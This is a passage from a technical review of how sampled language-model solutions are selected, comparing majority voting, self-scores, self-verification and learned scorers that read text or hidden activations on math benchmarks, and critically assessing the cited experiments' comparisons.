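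GPT-4 was independent of Gemma-7B, but it was also far larger and much better at mathematics, so independence may have had little to do with its success. The result also seems to contradict *Generative Verifiers*, where small trained scorers beat a larger prompted judge. However, GPT-4 could solve most GSM8K problems itself, while Gemini 1.0 Pro failed on about a quarter of them. The tasks also differed, since deciding whether to revise a solution requires a cutoff that works across all problems, while best-of-N only requires a good ranking within each problem.

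The fine-tuned copies looked more useful when Zhang and colleagues used them to weight votes among 10 candidates. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.3% with a single answer to 39.5% with weighted voting for Gemma-7B, and from 37.2% to 44.3% for LLaMA-2-13B. The comparison doesn't include an unweighted vote, so voting alone may account for some or all of the improvement.

In Song and colleagues' pairings, gains rose with the size of the judge, with no reported drop where the judge and generator were the same model. This hints that models are not especially bad at spotting their own mistakes, since a generator paired with itself should then have done worse than its size would predict. But models from one family learn from similar data, so a smaller or larger relative may miss many of the same mistakes.

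Iyengar's eight judges shared errors, so even separately trained models are not fully independent. None of these experiments isolates the effect of independence. Doing so would require training two scorers of equal size on the same labeled candidates, one starting from the generator and the other from an unrelated model.

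## Experiments with scorers that read the model's internal activations

The learned scorers described so far take a candidate's text as input. Another kind takes the generator's *internal activations*, the vectors it computes while writing each token. Scorers of this kind are trained on labeled solutions, like other learned scorers, but they use the generator's own computations, as self-scoring does.

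Each layer of a generator produces one vector per token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The output layer converts the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token, and scores such as log-probability use only those probabilities. The vectors may also carry information about whether the solution is going well, even if that information has little effect on the next token. Since the generator has already computed these vectors, a scorer that reads them can be very small.

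### One score from the ends of steps

HSRM (hidden-state reward model), by Li and Zhu, leaves the generator unchanged and scores a candidate as follows.

1. Split the solution into steps, mainly at blank lines and at line breaks that follow a full stop.
2. Take the last layer's vector at the token just before each break and at the final token.
3. Shrink each vector to 256 numbers with a linear map.
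4. Pass the sequence through a two-layer transformer, so that each step's vector can take in information from the other steps.
5. Average the results and convert the average into one score with another linear map.

For Qwen3-1.7B, whose vectors each hold 2,048 numbers, the map in step 3 has about 0.5 million weights and the transformer about 1.6 million. Li and Zhu also replaced the transformer with a network of 0.4 million parameters that processes each step separately and averages the results. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same (85.8% with this network, 85.6% with the transformer), which suggests that most of the useful information is already in the vectors.

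Each generator and benchmark had its own scorer, trained on 64 candidates per problem with a pairwise ranking loss. The scorers need few training problems. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, best-of-8 accuracy was 83.4% after training on 25 problems and 86.2% after training on 500.

### Where the signal lies

One experiment kept the generator (Qwen3-1.7B), the GSM8K problems and the approximate size of the scorer fixed, and varied the input.

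| Input to the scorer | Best-of-8 accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Last step's vector | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| All steps' vectors | 86.3% | 0.714 |
| All steps' vectors, from the top four layers | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| Text plus all steps' vectors, from the top four layers | 86.2% | 0.707 |

A scorer that read only the last step's vector got most of the improvement over one that read the text, probably because the generator's attention had already gathered information from the whole solution into that vector. Adding the text to the vectors didn't help.

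Li and Zhu conclude that the gain comes from the activations and not from the design of the scorer. But their text scorer started from random weights and had to learn to read English and follow arithmetic from solutions to 500 problems, whereas the activations came from a pretrained model that had already processed the problem and the solution. The comparison shows how valuable that pretraining is, but not that the activations contain information missing from the text. Strictly speaking, they can't, because feeding the same problem and solution back through the generator reproduces the same vectors, apart from rounding.

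The comparison with their main text baseline, EORM, leaves the same doubt. EORM has 53 million parameters but only two layers, and Li and Zhu retrained it on the same candidates. HSRM matched or beat it in 15 of 16 settings with Qwen3 generators, and beat it by 3.1 to 8.1 points in all six settings with Llama generators. HSRM did almost as well as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a pretrained text scorer with seven billion parameters, on GSM8K, but generally did worse on harder benchmarks, especially AIME. This comparison isn't matched either, because that scorer is a *process reward model*, trained on labels for individual steps.

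A closer match comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. Their scorer, SWIFT, is entirely linear apart from one gate. For each token t it joins the vectors from every layer into one long vector, and two linear maps turn that into a reward rₜ and a gate gₜ, which a logistic function keeps between 0 and 1. The candidate's score is

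$$R=\frac{\sum_t g_t\,r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

Suppose three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 3. Their plain average is 1.33, but with gates of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 the score is −0.3, because the middle token has the largest gate. For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters. Tokens with a large influence on the score include digits, mathematical symbols and the word "answer".

Guo and colleagues compared SWIFT with a pretrained seven-billion-parameter text scorer that they had fine-tuned on solutions from the same generators. With 64 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT reached 62.6% on MATH and the text scorer reached 50.2%. On GSM8K the text scorer was slightly ahead, at 91.0% against 90.6%. However, the text scorer was only lightly fine-tuned, by training a small set of added weights on one pair of correct and incorrect solutions per problem, while SWIFT learned from all eight solutions.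 The MATH result therefore shows that a scorer can learn from activations with little compute, but a more thoroughly trained text scorer might have closed the gap.

There is also direct evidence that much of the signal is available outside the generator's own activations. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, built a scorer called LiLaVe from decision trees. It takes vectors from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, predicts correctness from each vector separately and averages the predictions. They scored answers by Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, both from Phi's own activations and, separately, from those of Llama-3.1-8B as it read the finished answers.

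| Benchmark | AUROC from Phi's activations | AUROC from Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GSM-Symbolic with two extra clauses | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Linear equations | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| MATH-500 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

GSM-Symbolic consists of new versions of GSM8K problems made from templates. Llama received only the text of the answers, and its activations were almost as informative as Phi's.

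These AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so they partly measure how hard each question looks. When Piotrowski and colleagues trained scorers on activation vectors from single positions in Llama's own answers, even the vector at the first token predicted correctness better than chance, before Llama had written any reasoning.

### Against self-scores and the vote

Li and Zhu also compared HSRM with rules that need no training: total and mean log-probability, entropy, how much the entropy varies over the solution, and the length or number of steps. The table shows HSRM's best-of-8 accuracy minus that of the best of these rules, in percentage points.

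| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.4 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| MATH-500 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| AIME | +1.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench | +1.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +0.6 |

HSRM won in 12 settings, tied in two and lost in two, with an average lead of 0.6 points. Most of the individual differences are too small to mean much. The AIME test had only 70 problems, so one problem is worth 1.4 points. On GSM8K, a 0.4-point lead is about three problems out of 819.

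The comparison favors the untrained rules, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each setting after seeing the test results. The best rule was total log-probability in seven settings, choosing the shortest solution in three, and other rules in the remaining six. Picking one rule in advance would usually give lower accuracy, so the scorer's advantage over any single rule is larger than 0.6 points.

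However, Li and Zhu didn't compare HSRM with two stronger baselines, majority voting and prompting the generator to judge its own candidates. The second was the best self-score in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. HSRM's average lead of 0.6 points over the best untrained rule therefore doesn't show whether it would beat majority voting. Korman's scorer, for example, easily beat log-probability on GSM8K but only tied with majority voting.

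*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compares a scorer of the same name with both self-scores and voting. The scorer is a transformer with fewer than ten million parameters that reads activations and predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. It was trained only on math problems. For a version of Qwen3-1.7B that deliberates before answering, a much larger language model labeled the steps. The test used ten candidates per problem.

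| Selection method | Three mathematics sets | StrategyQA | ScienceQA | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 57.5% | 43.2% | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| Sequence probability | 64.2% | 50.9% | 59.7% | 60.6% |
| ReProbe | 68.4% | 51.8% | 45.9% | 60.6% |

ReProbe beat self-scoring by four points on mathematics but trailed it by 14 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where it did worse than a single attempt. Six text scorers trained to judge reasoning steps also trailed self-scoring on ScienceQA. A trained scorer can thus lose its advantage outside the subject it was trained on, a risk that doesn't apply to a score from token probabilities because it isn't trained on a subject. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, however, four versions of ReProbe got 95.8 to 97.1% on ScienceQA, compared with 92.5% for majority voting. On GSM8K they got 96.1 to 97.8%, and majority voting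 got 97.6%.

Piotrowski and colleagues drew up to 16 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B on four mathematics sets, and voting weighted by LiLaVe's scores was the most accurate rule on all of them. Its lead over a plain vote was largest on MATH. On the GSM-Symbolic sets, the lead was small and shrank as they added samples. Best-of-N with the same scores was less accurate than the plain vote at the higher sample counts. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest this may be because larger pools are more likely to contain wrong answers with high scores.

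LiLaVe also had a higher AUROC than both self-scores tested. On MATH-500 it reached 0.88, compared with 0.79 for Llama's rating of its own confidence from 1 to 10 and 0.67 for the log-probability of the final tokens. These figures again come from comparing answers to different questions.

### Larger pools, new problems and long deliberation

HSRM gained little from more candidates. Li and Zhu kept the trained scorers fixed and enlarged the GSM8K pools from 8 to 64 candidates.

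| Generator | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.8% | 84.3% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.6% | 95.5% | 95.9% | 95.8% |

On MATH-500, with an earlier training and test split, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 raised accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points. Li and Zhu suggest that accuracy was already close to coverage in many of these settings. That is plausible for the larger generators on GSM8K, where even perfect selection could add only a few points. Because accuracy rose so little and coverage tends to rise with more candidates, the selection gap can have narrowed only slightly.

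SWIFT improved accuracy much more on MATH than on GSM8K. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MATH rose from 47.2% for a single attempt to 55.4% for best-of-N with 4 candidates, 59.4% with 16 and 62.6% with 64. On GSM8K, the same generator gained ten points from the first four candidates and nothing after that. The generator and benchmark therefore matter at least as much as the scorer's design. Guo and colleagues' main tables don't include self-scores or majority voting, so SWIFT's gains on MATH don't show that it beats either.

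To test whether HSRM generalizes beyond the benchmark it was trained on, Li and Zhu trained it only on GSM8K or only on MATH-500 and applied it to OlympiadBench. It beat EORM with all four Qwen3 generators and scored close to the seven-billion-parameter text scorer. All of these scorers remained far below coverage, which means many pools contained a correct solution that none of them reliably selected.

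LiLaVe's performance on one new set of problems is a poor guide to its performance on another, even within mathematics. A version trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH-500, almost as high as the 0.88 of a version trained on MATH. But the version trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.53 on linear equations, compared with 0.93 for a version trained on similar equations.

A reasoning model produces deliberation before its final solution, so a scorer can read activations from the steps of both or from those of the solution alone. Li and Zhu compared these two options using Qwen3 on MATH-500.

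| Generator | Steps read | Accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | deliberation and solution | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | solution only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | deliberation and solution | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | solution only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

Leaving out the deliberation improved the ranking, by a large margin for the 4B model. Li and Zhu suggest that a generator may pursue a wrong idea during its deliberation and later abandon it, so activations from that part of the deliberation reflect the abandoned idea rather than the final answer. Montgomery and colleagues also got better results from a text scorer when they removed the deliberation. The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported averages and spreads are consistent with three runs on only 100 problems, and AUROC uses only the problems with both correct and incorrect samples, which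 may have been few at this level of accuracy.

### Reading all the candidates together

All the scorers above rate each candidate separately, and any agreement between candidates is counted only afterward, in a vote. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer that takes the whole pool of candidates as input at once. Their main generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

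When a candidate ends, the system prompts the generator to state its final answer and keeps the last layer's vectors for the tokens of that answer only. In early trials, including the reasoning tokens made the scorer generalize worse. The system then joins the vectors from all N candidates into one sequence, with a learned marker for each candidate, and passes them through a single transformer layer. In such a layer, *attention* updates each vector with a weighted average taken over the others. The Multi-Sequence Verifier computes this average under three different restrictions, called masks. One lets a token draw on every candidate, another only on its own candidate, and another only on candidates with an equivalent answer. Each part of the attention mechanism blends the three results:

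$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\alpha_j\,\operatorname{softmax}\Bigl(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+\log M_j\Bigr)V$$

Here Q, K and V are linear functions of the answer vectors, d is a scaling constant, and the αⱼ are learned weights that sum to 1. The mask Mⱼ is 1 for permitted pairs of tokens and 0 for the rest. Its logarithm is 0 or minus infinity, so the forbidden pairs get no weight.

The scorer next adds a learned function of the answer's share of the vote and computes one number per candidate. It averages these numbers over candidates with equivalent answers and converts the average into a probability of being correct, so those candidates all get the same score. Best-of-N then works much like weighted voting, except that the scorer learns how much weight to give agreement.

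Kim and colleagues trained the network with cross-entropy on 64 solutions to each of 224 problems. As a control, they trained the same network on one candidate at a time. They also trained a small probe on the vector of the answer's last token. The table gives accuracy with 64 candidates. AMC12 is a high-school contest easier than AIME, and Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad problems.

| Selection method | MATH | OlympiadBench | AMC12 | AIME | Omni-MATH |
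|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.6% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Majority voting | 73.2% | 48.4% | 44.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% |
| Small probe | 74.3% | 51.1% | 52.7% | 49.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.9% | 52.2% | 55.2% | 46.9% | 33.9% |
| Control | 72.5% | 46.3% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 31.8% |
| Control, weighted voting | 74.4% | 52.1% | 53.1% | 47.1% | 31.8% |
| Multi-Sequence Verifier | 76.1% | 53.7% | 58.7% | 51.0% | 35.4% |

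The paper's headline gain of "up to 6%" is relative. On AMC12, its method scored 58.7%, which is 6% more than the best rival's 55.2%. The difference is 3.4 points, or about five of the 134 problems. On the other sets, the lead over the best rival was between 1.1 and 2.0 points. The method was ahead on four of the five sets when it had 16 candidates to choose from. It was not the best on any set with four candidates, a pool too small to give much information about which answers recur.

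The lead over majority voting was much larger, reaching 15 points on AIME, and even the small probe beat the vote on every set. This is some of the clearest evidence that a learned scorer can add to voting on hard problems. However, the lead may be partly due to Kim and colleagues' cap of 4,096 tokens per solution, which can cut off a reasoning model before it finishes. The system then prompts the model for an answer anyway. The scorer may detect from the activations that this answer is a guess, while a plain vote gives it the same weight as any other.

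The experiments also included GenSelect, a form of self-scoring in which the generator compares the candidates in writing and picks the best. With 16 candidates on AIME, GenSelect scored 35.6%, within a tenth of a point of voting, and the Multi-Sequence Verifier scored 46.2%. The verifier beat GenSelect by 10.6 points on AIME, 8.5 on AMC12 and between 1.5 and 2.4 on the other three sets. The generator had 1.5 billion parameters, and Song and colleagues found that models of this size gain little from checking their own work.

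The comparison with the control under weighted voting is the fairest measure of what reading the pool together adds, since both methods then use agreement. The difference ranges from 1.6 points on OlympiadBench to 5.5 on AMC12. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which answers agree. In a version for unfinished solutions, with 16 candidates on AIME, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.038. It rose to 0.045 without the mask for equivalent answers, but only to 0.040 without the mask that covers all candidates.

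Kim and colleagues also replaced the program that decides whether two answers are equivalent with a coin flip, then retrained the scorer. Its accuracy on Omni-MATH fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%, while weighted voting with the small probe fell from 32.1% to 24.6%. They take this as a sign of robustness, and the retrained scorer did learn to ignore the useless signal. But 33.6% is almost exactly what the small probe gets from single candidates, so the scorer lost nearly all the benefit of reading the pool together.

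The advantage held for three other generators, with gains of 0.7 to 4.0 points over the best single-candidate method at 64 samples. The largest gain came from Llama-3.2-1B, which isn't a reasoning model.

To save time, the version for unfinished solutions prompts the model for a tentative answer whenever "Wait" appears in a candidate, then scores that answer. Once one score passes a threshold, the system stops generating all the candidates. On MATH, this version matched the best accuracy of the single-candidate scorers with less than half as many tokens.

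### Who can read the activations

Reading activations requires running the generator with software that exposes its internal vectors. Companies can do this with their own models, and anyone with suitable hardware can do it with a model whose weights are public. People who use a commercial model over the internet usually receive only text, sometimes with a few token probabilities. For this reason, Guo and colleagues see model providers as the natural users of SWIFT.

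Another version of SWIFT uses the generator's raw output numbers for the next token, which some commercial services have made available. With 64 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 55.8% on MATH, compared with 62.6% for the version that uses activations. The tests used open models with the numbers for every possible token, so a service that reveals only the few most likely tokens would probably support a weaker scorer.

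Another way around the restriction is to have an open model read the finished text, as Llama did with Phi's answers. This adds one pass through the open model per candidate. Llama was larger than Phi in that experiment, so the result doesn't show that a small open model could judge the answers of a much stronger closed one.

Even with full access to the models, a scorer trained on one generator's vectors can't be applied directly to another's, so each new generator needs its own probe, as Ni and colleagues note. Text scorers don't have this restriction, although their accuracy can depend on the generator.

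Storage depends on how many vectors a scorer uses. At two bytes per number, HSRM's step vectors for a Qwen3-1.7B candidate take at most about 0.4 megabytes. SWIFT uses vectors from every layer, which would take about 135 megabytes for a 500-token solution by Llama-3.1-8B. A system can avoid saving them by computing each token's reward and gate during generation and keeping only the running sums. Extracting activations can also slow generation, and Piotrowski and colleagues warn that the slowdown may be significant in practice.

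## Experiments that increase the number of samples

Researchers have measured how the accuracy of learned scorers, self-scores and voting changes as the pool grows, in some cases to 10,000 candidates.

### The first curves

The earliest of these experiments is in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which tested best-of-N on GSM8K with a 6-billion-parameter scorer. Accuracy improved up to 400 candidates per problem and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly, which are more likely to appear among more candidates. The scorer was trained on only 100 samples per problem, so the largest pools probably also contained mistakes that were rare in its training data.

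Accuracy rose further when the researchers took a majority vote among the k highest-scored candidates. This is best-of-N when k = 1 and ordinary majority voting when k = N. In the baker's problem, the three highest-scored candidates answer 64, 28 and 28, so the vote gives 28, the correct answer. A vote among the top six also gives 28, but a vote among all eight gives 18.

The best number of voters, k, was 3 to 5 with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200, so the best share of candidates fell from 3 to 5% to about 1%. Even the top 1% of the larger pool includes enough candidates to outvote a few wrong ones with inflated scores.

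In 2024, Brown and colleagues extended the curves to 10,000 samples, using Llama-3 generators with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Majority voting, best-of-N with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and voting weighted by that model's scores all leveled off at around 100 samples on both GSM8K and MATH.

Coverage kept rising, and for most models and tasks it roughly followed

$$c=\exp(a\,k^{\,b})$$

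where k is the number of samples and a and b are negative constants fitted to the data. For the 8B model on MATH, a curve of this form through the measured values at 100 and 10,000 samples gives about 95% coverage at 1,000. Because accuracy had leveled off, the selection gap kept widening.

Some of that coverage may be luck. The tiny model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, but 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, which a model can sometimes guess. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers only on GSM8K, so their check doesn't rule out lucky guesses on MATH. The reasoning that accompanies a lucky guess provides no good basis for selecting it, so coverage at very large N probably overstates what a scorer that judges reasoning could achieve.

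### A small scorer for a large generator

Montgomery and colleagues produced fuller curves for their 1.5-billion-parameter scorer. Their main generator, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is about 20 times larger. They sampled 128 candidates for each AIME problem and 64 for each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and in LiveBench Math, which combines recent contest problems with newly generated exercises.

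Besides the three usual selection rules, they tested pessimistic voting, which penalizes answers that few candidates support. Each answer a gets the value

$$\bar r_a-\alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}$$

where n_a is the number of candidates with that answer and r̄_a is their average score. The rule returns the answer with the highest value. At α = 0, only the average score counts. When α is very large, the penalty dominates and the most common answer wins, as in majority voting. For the baker's eight candidates, ln N is 2.08.

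| Answer | Votes | Average score | Value at α = 0.5 | Value at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 0.275 | 0.07 | −1.80 |
| 28 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.44 | −1.90 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.43 | −4.25 |

The correct answer, 28, wins for any α between 0.48 and 4.1, though only narrowly at α = 0.5. It loses to the answer with the single high score below that range and to the answer with the most votes above it. Montgomery and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout. On held-out problems, accuracy peaked near 0.5 for pools of 4 to 32 candidates and declined slowly at higher values.

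The table shows accuracy with 32 candidates.

| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic voting | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Best-of-N scored lower than the plain vote on all three mathematics sets, by almost six points on AIME 2025. It scored slightly higher than the vote on GPQA, although the scorer was trained only on mathematics. The two rules that combine scores with votes did best on every set.

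Montgomery and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about half a point for AIME, but these intervals reflect only the noise from drawing 32 candidates out of the pool. Pessimistic voting's 2.5-point lead over the plain vote on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one problem. The consistency of the leads across the four sets supports combining scores with votes more than the size of any one lead does.

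On AIME, the two combined rules stayed roughly two to six points above the plain vote as the pool grew from 2 to 128 candidates. On AIME 2024, the lead shrank from 3.7 points with 4 candidates to about 2 points with 32, probably because scores matter more when there are few votes.

Best-of-N accuracy, by contrast, soon leveled off and then fell. It was slightly behind the vote in small pools and far behind in large ones.

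Montgomery and colleagues found a similar pattern with generators of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The combined rules still beat the vote at all three sizes, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter scorer. This result is more encouraging for small scorers than Song and colleagues' finding that a larger generator's mistakes are harder to detect. Weighted voting may work with a less accurate scorer, because a modest tendency to score correct candidates higher is enough to change a close vote.

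The researchers also varied how long the 32B generator could reason by cutting it off after a fixed number of tokens, from 0 to 16,384, and making it answer. With 32 candidates, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of this limit, whichever selection rule they used. Weighted and pessimistic voting beat the plain vote at every limit, and best-of-N again fell behind.

### Self-certainty with up to 64 samples

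Kang and colleagues measured how self-certainty, their score based on token probabilities, changes with the number of samples, N. They sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on benchmarks including LiveBench Math and CRUXEval, which asks for the output of short Python programs. The larger pool had 64 candidates, except on LiveBench Math, where it had 32.

| Test set | Single answer | Self-certainty, N = 8 | Vote, N = 8 | Self-certainty, larger pool | Vote, larger pool |
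|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| MATH | 49.1% | 54.6% | 58.6% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveBench Math | 17.7% | 20.9% | 22.5% | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| CRUXEval | 42.9% | 45.4% | 47.6% | 45.8% | 50.4% |

Choosing the most certain candidate worked better in larger pools, but the vote improved faster on three of the four sets. The vote's lead grew from 4.0 to 6.7 points on MATH and stayed at 2.1 on GSM8K.

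A reasoning model gave the same result. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on medium-difficulty MATH problems, self-certainty scored 83.3% and the vote scored 83.6% at 4 candidates. At 64 candidates, self-certainty rose only to 84.1%, while the vote rose to 87.6%.

Self-certainty did better in large pools than other scores based on token probabilities. On LiveBench Math, it kept improving up to 64 candidates, while perplexity, entropy and the other alternatives leveled off or declined after 16. On MATH, weighting the vote by self-certainty rank beat the plain vote by 0.5 points with 8 candidates and 0.7 with 64, using the best exponent for each pool.

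Prompting the generator to read all the candidates together and pick the most consistent one became less accurate as the number of candidates grew. From 8 to 64 candidates, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.7% on GSM8K and from 43.8% to 41.3% on CRUXEval. One likely reason is the length of the prompt, which has to contain every candidate. On some test sets, more than a fifth of the prompts would not fit in the model's context window.

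Kang and colleagues liken self-certainty's improvement with more samples to that of reward models. But their main results include no reward model, so they don't show whether self-certainty or a reward model would choose better from the same candidates.

### Self-verification with 200 samples

Written self-verification can improve much further as N grows when the generator is strong and checks each candidate many times. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, as both generator and judge. Their method has three steps.

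1. Sample 200 candidates.
2. Check each candidate 50 times. In each check, the model rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors and gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. The candidate's score is the share of "correct" verdicts.
3. If the leading candidates score within five percentage points of one another and disagree on the answer, compare them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The candidate that wins the most pairings is chosen.

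On every set except AIME, the experiments saved computation by making ten checks first and dropping candidates that did badly. The method still uses far more computation than a vote. The table gives the number of problems solved. LiveBench Reasoning consists of logic and spatial puzzles.

| Test set | Problems | Single attempt | Vote, N = 200 | Vote, N = 1,000 | Self-verification, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
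| AIME 2024, second paper | 15 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

Going from 200 to 1,000 samples hardly changed the results of the vote. On AIME, a vote over 50 samples was as accurate as one over 10,000. Self-verification was still improving at 200 samples, so its lead over the vote grew with the number of samples.

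Each figure comes from a single run, and the AIME result is weak evidence by itself. If self-verification solved the four problems that the vote solved plus four more, the methods disagreed on only four problems, and one of two equally good methods would win all four by chance one time in eight. The 22-problem lead on LiveBench Reasoning is much stronger evidence.

The method's last step, comparing solutions in pairs, was essential on MATH-500. Without it, self-verification solved 457 problems, three fewer than the vote. The model scored too leniently, giving the top three candidates an average of nearly 90%, so the scores often didn't separate them. Comparing two solutions directly shows the model where they differ, which makes an error easier to find.

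Self-verification can select a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote, as one AIME problem shows. The problem is to count the ordered triples of nonnegative integers that add up to 300 and satisfy a second equation. Only one of the 200 candidates had the correct answer, 601.

| Final answer | Candidates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (correct) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
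| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |
| ten other answers | 29 | 0.38 or less |

A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct candidate, but it also gives the judge more wrong ones to reject. To separate these effects, Zhao and colleagues looked only at problems that had at least one correct candidate and that the vote had not already solved. Accuracy on these problems rose as the pool grew, even though the number of checks per candidate stayed the same. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with no gaps in its reasoning, which is easier to confirm.

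Self-verification didn't always select a correct candidate when there was one. On AIME, 11 of the 15 problems had a correct candidate, but the method solved only 8. On one set of olympiad questions within LiveBench Math, it scored 22.7%, below the 25.0% from voting. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the questions' unusual format, which didn't suit their checking method.

The gains were smaller when Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, both generated and judged the candidates. Self-verification beat the vote by 12 problems on LiveBench Math and 5 on MATH-500, but the two tied on LiveBench Reasoning. When Flash judged Pro's candidates, it solved 9 more problems than a vote over the same candidates on LiveBench Reasoning but 4 fewer on MATH-500. So the benefit of 200 candidates depends heavily on the judge.

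### The scorer advantage in larger pools

None of these experiments tests a learned scorer and a self-score on the same candidates at several pool sizes, so we have to infer how the learned scorer's advantage changes with N from how each method compares with the vote. The table gives the most likely direction of that change for each pair.

| Use of the learned scorer | Self-score | Scorer advantage as N grows |
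|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | most certain candidate | unclear, because both fall further behind the vote |
| Best-of-N | repeated self-verification by a strong model | shrinks, then reverses |
| Weighted voting | most certain candidate | grows |
| Weighted voting | vote weighted by rank of self-certainty | narrows but stays positive |
| Weighted voting | repeated self-verification by a strong model | shrinks and may reverse |

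These are rough inferences, because the experiments used different generators and problems. A well-trained scorer on an easy task could also do better than the table suggests.

In *Sample Wide, Pick Smart*, a student course project at Stanford, Kaur and Teixeira trained a scorer with 0.5 billion parameters for a generator of the same size. They measured best-of-N on 200 Countdown problems.

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
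|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer | 31.6% | 47.0% | 60.9% | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| Coverage | 31.6% | 47.3% | 61.7% | 72.7% | 78.0% |

The selection gap grew to only three points. On a separate set of 2,339 candidates, the trained scorer had an AUROC of 0.998. Before training, the same model had an AUROC of 0.76 with a plain prompt and 0.87 with 20 worked examples added.

The result agrees with Korman's on Countdown, but the pools held at most 16 samples, too few to show whether rare scoring errors would eventually lower accuracy. This is a single student project, so it shows what is possible on Countdown rather than what small scorers usually achieve.

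### When a score should override the vote

The rules that protect against inflated scores also make it harder for a rare correct answer to be chosen. In the AIME problem whose correct answer is 601, only one of the 200 candidates gave that answer, and it scored 0.98. With α = 0.5, pessimistic voting subtracts 1.32 from an answer that appears once, which would leave 601 with 0.98 − 1.32 = −0.34. The answer 1, with 124 votes, would lose only 0.02, so it would rank above 601 even if all 124 candidates had scored zero. In an ordinary weighted vote, those candidates would need an average score of just 0.008 to outweigh 601.

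How large the penalty should be depends on how reliable the highest scores are. The Heimdall paper introduced pessimistic voting with α = 0.1, using a larger scorer that writes out its checks. Montgomery and colleagues argue that a stronger scorer justifies a smaller α, particularly if it checks each candidate several times. At α = 0.1, the penalty for an answer with one vote out of 200 falls to 0.26, which would keep 601 in contention.

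A fixed α treats every problem alike. Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, trained a controller that decides separately for each problem. It starts with four candidates and can return the verifier's top choice, return the most common answer, or draw more samples, up to 48. For each option u, a small logistic model estimates the chance of success, p(u), using information such as the verifier's top score, its margin over the next candidate and the level of agreement. The controller picks the option with the highest value of

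$$p(u)-\lambda\,c(u)-\beta\,\varepsilon(u)$$

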